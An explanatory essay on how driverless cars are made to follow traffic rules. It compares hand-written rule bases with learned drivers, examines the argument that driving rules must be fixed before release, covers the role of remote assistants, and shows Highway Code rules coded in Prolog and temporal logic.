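# Driverless cars and traffic rules: writing them by hand before release or learning them from data

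## How a driverless car decides, and where traffic rules enter

A driverless car does all the driving itself within set conditions, and no human has to be ready to take over. By the summer of 2026, such cars were operating as taxis, but only in some cities, according to *Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske and Schmitz, 2026). Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, has driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles by its own count (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). Driverless cars encounter the same stop signs, speed limits and police officers as other cars, and their makers must make them respond lawfully.

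Engineers can get a driverless car to follow traffic rules in two broad ways. They can write a rule base by hand, which is a set of explicit, human-readable driving rules that a computer can apply. Or they can train a model on driving data until it drives acceptably. This produces a learned driver, whose behaviour is stored in numerical weights rather than in written rules such as "stop at a stop sign". In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) hand-wrote some of the junction rules in the UK Highway Code, the official guide to using the roads, as logic that a simulated car can query. They also argued that the general rules of behaviour have to be settled at build time, before a company releases a given version of the software, because nobody is at the wheel to decide later. How far that holds depends on how the car gets from detecting a road sign to braking.

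### From a stop sign to the brakes

Among the rules Sartor and his co-authors modelled is Rule 171 of the Highway Code, which covers junctions with a stop sign and a solid white line. A driver "MUST stop behind the line" and should then wait for "a safe gap in the traffic" before moving off. People do this in a few seconds and hardly notice the steps, but engineers have traditionally split the job into stages.

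A Waymo car's decision starts with three kinds of sensor. At the junction, cameras read the sign. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, measures the three-dimensional shape of the scene, including the distance to the line. Radar tracks the speed of a van on the main road and keeps working in rain, fog or dust. The car also carries a detailed map made in advance. Waymo treats the map as another input, which lets the on-board computer focus on whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign. A stop sign can therefore enter the system either because somebody recorded it on the map or because the car detects it while driving.

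Perception turns sensor signals into statements such as "stop sign, 40 metres ahead" or "van approaching from the right at 30 mph". Every rule in a rule base depends on these statements, so "if there is a stop sign, stop" has no effect until perception detects a stop sign. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects and their attributes, which a written rule can refer to. It also outputs embeddings, which are strings of numbers that later parts of the model use directly but that a rule-writer could not read as sentences.

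A list of objects isn't enough to interpret some scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash site. For these scenes, Waymo adds a vision-language model, trained on images and text together, that supplies hints about what the scene means. Waymo considers such models too slow and too weak in spatial awareness to control the car on their own.

The next step is prediction, which estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. The car needs this estimate to apply Rule 171, because whether a gap is safe depends on whether the van will reach the junction before the car has cleared it. The car cannot determine that from a snapshot of the road, however accurate.

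The planner then chooses the path and speed for the next few seconds. It might compare braking gently to a halt at the line with rolling slowly across it. Engineers can write the stop rule into the planner as a constraint, so that it discards every plan that crosses the line without stopping. They can also write it as a penalty on such plans, but other considerations, such as a smoother ride, may outweigh the penalty, so the car will sometimes break the rule. Finally, a controller converts the chosen path into steering angles and brake pressure, and the process repeats with fresh sensor data.

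Avoiding collisions is separate from obeying the law in this chain. In Sartor and colleagues' simulation, the cars can drive and avoid each other with the legal rules switched off. When the rules are on, a car that has stopped at the stop sign queries the rule base to check whether it may enter the junction.

Some cars don't have these internal divisions. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems, in which a single model is trained to turn sensor input into driving output. When such a model is running, it has no separate stop rule. Engineers introduce the rule earlier, through the examples and scores they use in training, and can test afterwards whether the model follows it. Some companies also add a checker, a separate component that accepts or rejects each movement the model proposes and can apply written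 rules.

### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

How many traffic rules a car needs depends on where, and in what conditions, its makers let it drive. The industry takes its vocabulary for this from standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineers' association SAE International. The standard sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The levels apply to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at different levels during a trip. They also describe who has which role, regardless of what anyone actually does, so a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver.

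US regulators have adopted the same scale. In its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) defines Level 4 as a system that does all the driving in certain circumstances, without a human ready to take over. Level 5 does so in all circumstances. At Level 3, a human still has to take back control whenever the system requests it. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) found no Level 5 vehicles on the market and found Level 4 only in limited services such as city taxis, so in practice a driverless car is a Level 4 car.

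The "certain circumstances" of Level 4 are called the operational design domain, or ODD. A discussion draft of the *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, defines it as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed the system. These include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of road or traffic. For example, according to 2024 entries in the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*, the robotaxi company Zoox had approval for Foster City at up to 40 mph and a few named streets in San Francisco at up to 45 mph, at any hour, in clear conditions, light rain and fog.

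An operational design domain (ODD) can grow, as when California widened Waymo's permitted area in November 2025 to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). Waymo had not yet announced when it would start serving the new areas, so the area where a car is permitted to drive can be much larger than the area where people can hail one.

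The ODD lets rule-writers postpone some rules. A company that keeps its cars away from railway crossings, for example, can write the rules for crossings later. A Level 5 car would need all the traffic rules. The ODD's help is limited, however, because conditions can change during a trip. If thick fog comes down on a car built for clear weather, the car has to reach what the House draft calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Traffic rules also determine where it may lawfully stop.

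### Law, guidance and custom

"Traffic rules" covers at least three different things, which bind drivers in different ways. The Highway Code marks one of the boundaries between them with highlighted words. Sartor and colleagues point out that the provisions with a highlighted MUST or MUST NOT rest directly on legislation, such as the Road Traffic Act 1988, and that a driver who breaks one commits an offence. Most of the other provisions are official guidance, which describes what a good driver does in words like "should" and "take extra care". People generally know how to act on this guidance, but a computer needs someone to add the common sense that the wording leaves out.

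Rule 171 uses MUST for stopping behind the line but not in its sentence about a safe gap. The legally binding part is also easier to program, because whether a car is behind the line is a matter of geometry. "Safe gap" is harder because it has what lawyers call open texture, meaning that its definition does not settle how it applies to a new case, such as a van travelling at a particular speed on a wet road.

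Drivers follow unwritten customs as well as traffic law. They settle who goes first with a glance or a wave, keep pace with traffic moving a few miles an hour over the limit, or cross a line they should not cross to get round a stationary lorry when nothing is coming. Some of this is plainly illegal, but most people on the road accept it. Custom can also affect what the law requires, because courts consider what a careful driver ought to have expected. One Dutch court remarked that cyclists riding in the dark without lights are nothing unusual in a large city like Amsterdam. A car whose software assumed that every bicycle has a light would be relying on the written rules where a court might consider local habit.

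### Regimentation, reasoning and training

Researchers in artificial intelligence and law distinguish three approaches to making a car lawful, and the stop sign shows how they differ.

Regimentation means building the car so that it cannot break the rule. For instance, the software might keep the brakes on at a stop sign until the wheels have stopped completely. Engineers can verify such a design before release with model checking, in which a program searches a model of the system for any state that violates the rule. California already requires regimentation in one respect. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must identify its car's operational design domain (ODD) and certify that the car is designed to be incapable of driving itself outside that domain.

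Regimentation is attractive because it guarantees that the car follows a rule, but guaranteeing one rule can make the car break another. In 2015, police in California stopped a Google car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue of traffic behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety. The cap prevented speeding, but the officer was concerned about a different rule, which prohibits driving so slowly that it impedes normal traffic. Regimentation suits conditions that designers can list in advance, but many conditions on an open road can't be listed that way.

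In the reasoning approach, the car carries a rule base and applies it while driving. Sartor and colleagues use this design in simulated cars, which query the rules and get an answer along with the steps that led to it. Nobody has to foresee every combination of circumstances, because the logic works out the consequences of the rules as situations arise. However, the logic cannot define "safe gap" or recognise a justified exception that no one has programmed.

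A trained car learns lawful behaviour from examples and practice, without being given explicit rules. It may pick up the informal signals drivers use, such as glances and waves, which are hard to write as rules, but it may also pick up the rolling stops of the people it learned from. Like a regimented car, it cannot reason about the law. A regimented design can come with a proof that it follows the rules, at least for a model of the system, whereas the evidence for a trained design comes from testing.

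On this view, all three approaches need a formal statement of the law that is precise enough for a computer to derive what the rules require in a given case. A car that reasons about the law obviously needs one. The other two approaches need one for checking, because the makers still have to judge whether the car's behaviour is lawful, and reading the rules one at a time gives wrong verdicts. Dutch law obliges drivers to keep as far to the right as possible, lifts that obligation in motorway traffic jams, and ranks a police officer's instructions above both provisions. A test that looked only at the keep-right rule would fail a car that an officer had just waved into the left lane. The right verdict depends on all the applicable rules and their order of priority, and people who work that out by hand for every scenario will make mistakes. A formal statement also shows engineers which parts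 of a design to revisit when the law changes.

That is a good argument for having a formal statement, but a weaker one for calling it indispensable. A company could instead have experienced drivers grade recorded trips, or train another model to grade them. Waymo does something like the latter with its Critic, an AI system that looks for undesirable driving, from breaches of traffic law to uncomfortable braking, though it is unclear from the company's description whether the system relies on formal rules. A formal statement also doesn't remove the open texture of a rule. Testing compliance with Rule 171 still requires deciding whether the gap was safe, so somebody has to supply a number or a judgement. The makers don't need to capture the full legal meaning of a safe gap, however. They can use a more cautious policy, such as a minimum gap that no court would call unsafe, as long as it doesn't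 keep the car waiting too long at the junction.

The driverless services of late 2026 combine these approaches in different proportions. Waymo pairs a learned driver with a checker that tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. It operated in eleven US cities according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026), and was still expanding in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Tesla relies much more on learning. Its system is end-to-end, and according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, the company is trying to develop it from driver assistance into full autonomy.

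## The argument that driving rules must be fixed before the car drives

Someone driving an injured friend to hospital who meets a red light at an empty junction can decide on the spot whether to wait. According to Sartor and colleagues, people thinking about breaking a traffic rule weigh, among other things, the chance of getting caught, the chance of an accident, the time they would save and the size of the fine. The authorities sometimes accept a driver's reasons afterwards, for instance when someone caught speeding explains that it was a medical emergency.

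A driverless car has no driver to do this weighing. Sartor and his co-authors conclude that for such cars "the general behavioural rules have to be determined at build time". They make the point in a couple of sentences and leave some of the steps out. In full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Traffic rules leave some choices open, such as whether to break a rule in an emergency, and something has to settle how a car will respond.
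2. In an ordinary car, the driver can settle these choices while driving.
3. In a driverless car, no human takes decisions while the car is driving.
4. If no human settles a choice during the drive, humans must have settled it beforehand.
5. Therefore, the makers of a driverless car have to determine its general rules of behaviour at build time.

Sartor and colleagues don't state premise 4, but the conclusion needs it. Without it, the software might settle a choice during the drive in a way nobody had planned. The word "general" in the conclusion matters because engineers can only decide in advance how the car will deal with approaching vans, not whether it should pull out in front of a particular van on a particular wet morning.

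Another argument reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning the missing driver. In the past, manufacturers designed the brakes and steering, and the person at the wheel decided how to use them. The developer of a driverless car does both jobs, which makes driving behaviour part of the product. Engineers can't design or test a product properly without some account of what it should do, so they need to articulate the car's driving principles when they design it. This argument would hold even if a human were on call throughout the trip. Sartor and colleagues' argument requires only that something has determined the car's behaviour, whereas this one requires stated principles that other people can read.

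### Reasons for writing the rules by hand

Sartor and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, and they have other reasons for doing so besides the build-time argument.

Some researchers want people and cars to share one readable code. They write the rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into logic, and keep the structure as close as they can to that of the Highway Code. If this worked for the whole code, nobody would have to keep a legal text and a separate software version consistent. They also consider a shared code fair. People reasonably expect a machine that replaces a driver to be at least as safe as the driver, so both should meet the same standard of conduct.

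A single code is hard to achieve, however, because some driving rules assume that the driver has a human body. Singapore's technical reference for driverless cars, TR 68, states that the rule about checking the rear-view mirror before changing lane doesn't apply to them. A car with cameras on every side doesn't need this rule, though it still has to detect what is behind it. Human drivers and driverless cars could share the purpose of the rule and most of the code, but probably not all of it.

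Sartor and colleagues also give predictability as a reason. With the legal rules switched off, the simulated cars in *Mind the Gaps* behave more like a swarm. The researchers think this could be very efficient on roads where all the vehicles are automated and can communicate. But on a city street, pedestrians and human drivers have to predict what a car will do next, which is easier if it follows the rules they know.

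But other road users see only how a car moves, so they can predict a learned driver that stops at every stop sign and can still be surprised by a car that follows hand-written rules. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) cites Noah Goodall's finding that automated vehicles were 4.8 times more likely than human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall suggested that where and when the automated vehicles stopped at junctions probably contributed. The finding is several years old and may not apply to current cars, but it shows that careful driving can also surprise people.

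The best reason for writing rules by hand is that people can find out afterwards why the car acted as it did. Sartor and colleagues argue that we should be able to question an automated vehicle on the same grounds as a human driver. With a rule base, an investigator can enter the recorded facts of a collision, rerun the car's query and see which rules produced the answer. The investigator can also change a fact, such as the distance to a van, and see whether the answer changes. Engineers can run the same test on a learned driving system, but it shows them only how the car's movement changes, not why. Reed and colleagues see this as a serious problem when a manufacturer has to account for a crash.

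However, the steps that a rule base reports explain the car's movement only if the rule base helped to choose that movement. If a learned driver chose to pull out and a checker approved the choice, the checker's record explains the approval but not why the learned driver made that choice.

### Fixed in advance and written by hand

The argument that driving rules must be fixed before the car drives does not by itself favor hand-written rules, because learned rules are normally fixed by then too. A company normally finishes training a version of its driving software before releasing it, and the weights stay the same on every trip until the next release. The car's response to a stop sign is therefore fixed in advance, as it would be if an engineer had written the rule.

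A defender of Sartor and colleagues could reply that determining a rule means choosing it. If a driving system learns from human drivers to roll through stop signs, training has fixed that behaviour before release, but nobody at the company chose it, and perhaps nobody noticed it. When a person rolls through a stop sign, a court can at least ask about what they did.

This reply has force because a company should know what its cars will do at a stop sign, but that doesn't require a rule base in the car. The company can decide that its cars must stop completely, put that in a test specification and refuse to release any version that fails the test. People have then chosen and stated the rule in advance, but it is in the company's documents, and the car contains only learned weights.

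"Determined at build time" can therefore mean several things, and different designs satisfy different ones:

| Design | Is behaviour fixed before release? | Have humans stated the rule? | Does the car apply the stated rule while driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver that only imitates people | Yes | No | No |
| Learned driver tested against stated rules | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learned driver with a rule-based checker | Yes | Yes | Yes, to each proposed movement |
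| Hand-written rule base | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The build-time argument supports only the first column of answers, and the defender's reply adds the second. To support the third, Sartor and colleagues need either their point about questioning the car or evidence that testing a learned driver isn't enough.

Reed and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that training and testing are enough. Collisions are rare, so even a very large collection of driving data will miss some of the situations that matter most. They also argue that a car trained on examples doesn't acquire the values behind good driving, so it has no principles to apply in a new situation. The second claim may be too strong for recent systems that include models trained on text, because that text includes people's reasons for traffic rules. Whether this makes them drive better in unfamiliar situations still has to be tested.

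Rare situations are a problem for hand-written rules too. Reed and colleagues think nobody can write explicit rules for everything that might happen on the road. They propose fixing an "ethical goal function" in advance instead. This is roughly a way of scoring possible outcomes, so that a car can compare the risks of obeying a rule with the risks of breaking it and choose the action with the best expected result. Government bodies would define the function with input from citizens, regions could adopt different versions, and the authorities could revise it over time.

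Humans can give a car an explicit goal function before it drives, instead of a list of traffic rules. The function sets the relative importance of the things at stake, and the car combines these weights with what it perceives to decide, for example, whether to mount the pavement. This demands more of the car's perception and prediction, and somebody still has to justify the weights. But it is an alternative for anyone who accepts that humans should make the choices in advance and doubts that they can write enough rules.

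### What remote assistants decide

Premise 3, that no human makes decisions while the car is driving, isn't quite true of the services now on the road. They employ remote assistants who respond to queries from the car or suggest a path, usually without steering the car. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote assistants do, and the replies are the most detailed public account so far.

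Most of the companies said their assistants only give guidance. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, wrote that its assistants can offer information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure, but cannot drive the lorry. The lorry acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Nuro and Zoox described similar limits. Zoox's assistants can see the car's sensor data and planned actions, and may suggest a path.

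In an example from Motional's letter, a car meets unfamiliar traffic controls in a pick-up area, stops safely and sends an assistant a description of the scene with a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked lane. The car then checks its surroundings again and won't carry out the plan if, for example, an object is in the way.

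The word "advice" slightly understates the assistant's role here, because choosing between waiting and going round is the kind of choice a driver makes. May Mobility is more explicit that its assistants suggest or approve driving choices that may take the car outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". The company sets limits when it builds the system and lets a human approve exceptions while the car is driving, although the car can still reject, adjust or delay what the human suggests.

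Tesla gives its remote assistants the most control. It told Markey that they may change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it directly. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. This is meant to let them move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive in person. Waymo has a more limited tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road by moving it a short distance at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

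Waymo also gave the clearest staffing figures. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove more than four million miles a week. Because some vehicles are parked at any moment, mileage is a better guide to the assistants' workload than fleet size. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, so the fleet drove about 340 miles for each hour of an assistant's time. At an average of 20 mph, that would be 17 moving cars per assistant. The assistants answer requests, some as simple as checking whether a car is clean, and at that ratio they clearly aren't secretly driving the cars or watching each one continuously.

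Nobody outside the companies knows how often an assistant's answer changes what a car does. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Waymo did say that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant replies, and that requests per mile have fallen. Without the actual rates, it is hard to tell whether these services rely on human decisions rarely or routinely.

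The best reply on behalf of the build-time argument is that a remote helper can't answer fast enough in an emergency. Waymo puts the usual one-way delay on the connection at 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad, but the helper also has to look at the scene and answer, so the total is a matter of seconds. A car at 30 mph covers about 13 metres a second. It can't wait for somebody in another city to decide whether to brake for a child, so its makers must settle that response in advance.

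The connection can also fail. Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe if an assistant never answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. Such a fallback has to be in the vehicle before the trip begins, along with the conditions for requesting help and the test for whether to accept the answer. Remote assistants make some particular decisions instead of the makers, but the makers design the procedure.

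That procedure can go wrong. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, found that in January 2026 a Waymo car asked an assistant whether a school bus had active signals, was told "No", and drove past the bus's extended stop arms. The assistant gave the car a wrong fact but did not change its rule about school buses. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. If that is right, the makers also have to settle how the car words its questions and what the assistants know about local traffic law. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, though Waymo trains them on local road rules. Markey regards this as a safety risk and plans to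 propose legal standards for assistants' qualifications and location, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026).

Companies can also turn remote assistants' decisions into behaviour that is fixed before the next release. Motional says that plans reviewed by its assistants can become training data. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. Motional credits the drop to better lane changing and other ways of avoiding obstacles. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show how much the total fell, but they suggest that cars can learn to make some of the choices that people once made for them during the drive.

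### Passengers and the ethical knob

The passenger might also make decisions. In 2017, Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" for automated cars. Contissa is also an author of *Mind the Gaps*, but Giovanni Sartor is not the Galileo Sartor who led that paper. Sartor and Wyner, in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the knob as a control with which users set the car's moral priorities for extreme situations. A passenger might set it to favour protecting people inside the car or people outside it. The knob is partly meant to move liability from the manufacturer to the user who chose the setting.

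If cars had such a knob, their makers would no longer set all of their general rules. Two identical cars with the same software could behave differently in the same emergency because their passengers had different values. The knob challenges the build-time argument more directly than remote assistance does, because the passenger would be choosing a general principle, while a remote assistant usually deals with one blocked lane.

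But the makers still decide which settings the passenger can choose from and what the car does under each one, and they have to test all of them before release. The passenger also chooses before the emergency, and the car applies that choice when the emergency arrives. The knob therefore moves some of the advance decisions from the makers to the passenger, who can make them after the car is built, but no human decides during the emergency itself.

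The knob also applies to very few of a car's decisions. It doesn't determine, for example, how long the car should wait at a stop sign. Sartor and Wyner note that critics consider stark moral dilemmas a poor model of real driving, which is more variable and complex.

A setting for everyday driving would matter more often. Passengers might want to tell the car that they are in a hurry, for instance, and the maker could let this affect the route, the acceleration or even how readily the car breaks a speed limit. A maker that offered the last of these would be making a decision about traffic rules when it built the car. Sartor and Wyner's cars have a setting for how readily they break rules, but the car adjusts it, and Sartor and Wyner leave passenger control and liability for later.

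### General rules and decisions on the road

Even with no human involved, a car might not need every decision made in advance. In the reasoning approach, its makers set the general rules and the software works out how to apply them on the road.

Sartor and Wyner's framework, published in December 2025, works like this. They assume that machine learning handles both perception and the driving itself, and add a logic component that validates the actions the learned model proposes. The component uses three kinds of information:

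- beliefs, which are what the car perceives, such as a red light at a junction (and which the authors assume to be correct);
- an intention, which is the action the car is considering, such as entering the junction;
- a justification, which is the larger goal behind the trip, such as getting a patient to hospital.

The paper includes the justification on the grounds that nobody can list every abnormal situation in advance. Its rules therefore apply unless there is an exception, and the list of exceptions is left open. Programmers write the exception for emergency vehicles beforehand. Another car can obtain one during the drive by supplying a justification. It later passes this justification to a validator, a program that decides whether to impose a penalty, as a police officer or judge would.

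This is consistent with the build-time argument. The car finds its own reasons for breaking a rule, so it seems to decide for itself, but the authors wrote a general rule for those decisions before the simulated car moved. If the car perceives another road user whom it might hit by breaking a rule, it keeps to the rule. If it perceives nobody, it may be more flexible, for example by speeding or not stopping at a junction.

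The car's willingness to break rules also changes with experience, by a fixed formula. Each car has T tokens and a risk setting, b, which represents how likely it is to break a rule. Breaking a rule with penalty p requires at least p tokens. Afterwards, the car has T − p tokens and a risk setting of b × (1 − p/T). For example, a car with 12 tokens and a risk setting of 0.4 that breaks a rule with a penalty of 3 ends up with 9 tokens and a setting of 0.3. Doing so again leaves it with 6 tokens and a setting of 0.2. The risk setting falls in proportion to the remaining tokens, so a car with no tokens left stops taking risks. The formula and the car's history together determine its risk setting, so no programmer decides how the car will behave on its hundredth trip.

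The same answer applies to any car that learns or adapts while driving. Its makers may not know what it will do, but they chose the procedure by which it changes. This defends premise 4 but weakens it, because choosing a procedure is much less than choosing the results. A company could release a car that rewrites its own rules every night and truthfully say that it had determined the rewriting procedure at build time, but the company would not have done what Sartor and colleagues were asking for.

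Their later framework has a gap here. In the stop-sign rule as Sartor and Wyner print it, any justification creates an exception. Their examples of justifications include saving time as well as medical emergencies, so saving time could be enough to exempt a car from the rule. They describe the link between justifications and actions as a proof of concept that they have not yet formally defined, and they assume that somebody has already decided the car's goal. A human driver's most useful contribution is to judge whether a reason is good enough, and the framework has a place for that judgement in its logic but does not yet provide a way to make it.

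The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (August 2026) reported that Waymo's cars kept running into new situations that they had "no script to handle". A general rule such as "slow down and ask for help when unsure" applies even to situations that no engineer imagined, but it may work badly in them, for instance by leaving the car stopped in the path of a fire engine.

### The version that survives

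The objections call for a narrower argument, which no longer depends on the absence of every human:

1. A driverless car has to respond to some situations faster than a remote assistant could answer, and it has to be able to act when no assistant is available.
2. In slower situations, an assistant or passenger may make a choice, but the makers decide when the car asks, which answers it accepts and what settings it offers.
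3. Software that reasons or adapts during a trip does so by a procedure that its makers gave it.
4. Therefore, before they release the software, the makers have to settle a general policy for how the car responds to traffic rules, including when it may break one and when it should refer the question to a person.

"Settle" still has to mean more than "fix", because a company can fix a policy by accident, as with the learned driver that rolls through stop signs. The argument shows that the car will set off with some policy, whether or not anybody has examined it. Makers therefore have a strong reason to state what they want and test for it, since no driver will be there to correct a bad policy at the junction.

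The driving policy could consist of written rules, trained weights, a goal function or a mixture of these. Someone who wants it written by hand and stored in the car has to argue that it is useful to be able to read the rules and query the car about them. How useful this is depends on how faithfully engineers can turn a traffic rule into code.

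## Turning a traffic rule into computer code

Rule 171 has two sentences, one about stopping at the line and one about waiting for a safe gap. Sartor and Wyner print the rule at each stage of its conversion into code, so readers can check how much of the original remains. They write it by hand in Logical English, and software then converts it into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. People use a Prolog program by querying it.

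### Rule 171 line by line

Logical English reads like ordinary English but accepts only sentences that match a template. *You Take the High Road, and I’ll Take the Low Road* (Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example `*a person* is a parent of *a person*`, where the asterisks mark the parts that can vary. Articles replace the letters used as variables in algebra. "A vehicle" introduces a vehicle, and "the vehicle" refers back to the same one.

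Sartor and Wyner's version of Rule 171 has four lines:

| Logical English | Prolog | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| a vehicle must stop behind the line at a junction | `must(A, 'stop behind the line at a junction') :-` | Vehicle A has this duty if all the conditions below hold |
| if the vehicle is at the junction | `is_at(A, 'the junction'),` | A has reached the junction |
| and the vehicle sees stop sign | `sees(A, 'stop sign'),` | A's perception has reported a stop sign |
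| and the vehicle sees solid white line across the road | `sees(A, 'solid white line across the road').` | A's perception has reported the line |

In the Prolog column, `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and the full stop ends the rule. The capital A is a variable that can stand for any vehicle. The words in quotation marks are fixed labels with no meaning in Prolog, so replacing "stop sign" with "item 7" throughout would not change the conclusions. The perception system therefore has to supply facts under exactly these labels, and the planner needs instructions for acting on the answer "stop behind the line at a junction".

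Suppose the perception system records that a car called `ego`, the usual name for the vehicle running the software, is at the junction and detects both the sign and the line. The planner queries Prolog for `ego`'s duties. Prolog searches for a rule that concludes with a duty, substitutes `ego` for A and checks the three conditions in order. All three are among the facts, so it returns that the car must stop behind the line. If snow hides the line, the third fact is missing, and Prolog concludes that the car has no duty to stop because it treats anything it cannot prove as false.

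Whether the car may enter the junction is a separate question. The rule above can't answer it, because its only possible conclusion is a duty to stop. For permission to enter, Sartor and colleagues wrote two other rules in *Mind the Gaps*. A vehicle can enter if it has a green light and does not have to give way to another vehicle. It can also enter if it is an ambulance and does not have to give way. Their first example concerns a vehicle numbered 173, and Prolog handles it like this:

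1. The facts are that 173 is a car and has a red light. The question is whether 173 can enter the junction.
2. Prolog tries the ambulance rule, finds no fact that 173 is an ambulance, and abandons the rule.
3. It tries the green-light rule, finds no fact that 173 has a green light, and abandons that too.
4. No other rule gives permission to enter, so the answer is no.

An ambulance facing the same red light passes the test in step 2. Prolog then tries to prove that the ambulance must give way to another vehicle. The proof fails because the facts include no such vehicle, so Prolog returns yes. An investigator could read these steps after a crash.

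### What the code leaves out

Sartor and colleagues offer the two permission rules as a model of Rule 171, but neither rule mentions a stop sign. An ordinary car at a stop sign has no green light and is not an ambulance, so neither rule applies, even when the road is empty. With only the printed rules, the car would wait forever. The simulated world has a junction with stop signs, so the full program presumably contains another rule for it.

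The later version in the table does mention the sign but drops the second sentence of Rule 171, which requires a safe gap. Dal Pont and colleagues restore it with a rule that `ego` can move off if a safe gap exists in traffic, though someone still has to define a safe gap numerically. The new rule has no other conditions, so it doesn't require the car to have stopped, or even to be at a stop sign. A car waiting at a red light could derive permission from it to move off as soon as the cross traffic thinned out, unless another rule prevented that.

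Rule 170 of the Highway Code also loses a condition in Sartor and Wyner's code. The rule asks drivers to give way to pedestrians who are crossing, or waiting to cross, a road the driver is turning into or out of. In the code, a vehicle should give way if it is at a junction and a pedestrian is crossing or waiting to cross, whether or not the vehicle is turning. A car going straight on along a main road would therefore have to give way to somebody waiting to cross a side street, and on a busy shopping street it might hardly move.

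The coded Rule 171 also has a smaller gap. It doesn't link the stop sign to the junction the car is at or the direction the car is coming from, which is easy to miss because the English sounds right. A car on the main road could therefore be required to stop because it can see a sign facing the side road. Dal Pont and colleagues avoid part of this problem by making the sign a property of the junction, though not of a particular approach to it.

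These listings are short demonstrations from research papers, and an engineer could fix each fault in a line or two. The faults matter because the code still runs without an error message. Prolog would flag a missing bracket, but it doesn't check whether a rule includes every condition in the Highway Code.

An enforcement rule in *Mind the Gaps* has a similar fault. The simulation includes monitors, which stand in for traffic cameras and report possible offences. Under their red-light rule, a vehicle potentially violates "entering the junction" if it has a red light and is not stopped. A car that is 30 metres short of the line and braking normally for a light that has just turned red meets both conditions. If it is within the monitor's view, the monitor reports it for entering a junction that it has not reached.

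The validator, the program that reviews these reports, would not clear the braking car. It treats a violation as mitigated if the vehicle had permission to enter the junction, which is how an ambulance avoids a penalty, and as punishable otherwise. The braking car has a red light and therefore no permission, so its braking counts as a punishable violation. In practice, the result depends on the area the monitor covers, because a camera that covers only the area beyond the line will report only vehicles that have crossed it. The rule should still include the condition that the car has passed the line, so that it doesn't depend on how the camera is aimed.

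### Adding time

The red-light rule and the coded Rule 171 both describe a single instant. A car that has just stopped correctly is still at the junction and still detects the sign and the line, so the Prolog rule still requires it to stop. A programmer can add a fact such as "has stopped" and write more code to keep it up to date. Temporal logic instead makes time part of the language, by adding operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not".

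One way to write Rule 171 in temporal logic, with words in place of the usual symbols, is:

`always ( arriving → ( behind_line until ( stopped and behind_line and ( behind_line until safe_gap ) ) ) )`

Here `arriving` is true only at the moment the car first comes within, say, 30 metres of the line, and the arrow means "if this, then that". Whenever the car arrives, the formula requires it to stay behind the line until it has stopped there, and then until there is a safe gap. If `arriving` were true throughout the approach, a car pulling away after a proper stop would have to stop again, because for a moment it would still be approaching the line.

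The formula has another weakness. A gap may open while the car is waiting and close again before the car moves. The car has waited "until" a safe gap appeared, so it satisfies the formula even if it then pulls out in front of a lorry. Read literally, the Highway Code's sentence about waiting for a gap has the same loophole, but no driver would read it that way. An engineer has to close it with a second formula:

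`always ( crossing_line → safe_gap )`

Metric temporal logic adds time limits, so that a formula can require something to happen within t seconds. A survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), illustrates ordinary temporal logic with the rule that a car facing a red light must eventually stop before the intersection. While the car is still rolling towards the line, nobody can show that it has broken this rule, because it might stop later. With a deadline, the rule becomes:

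`always ( red_light_ahead → within 8 seconds ( stopped or green_light ) )`

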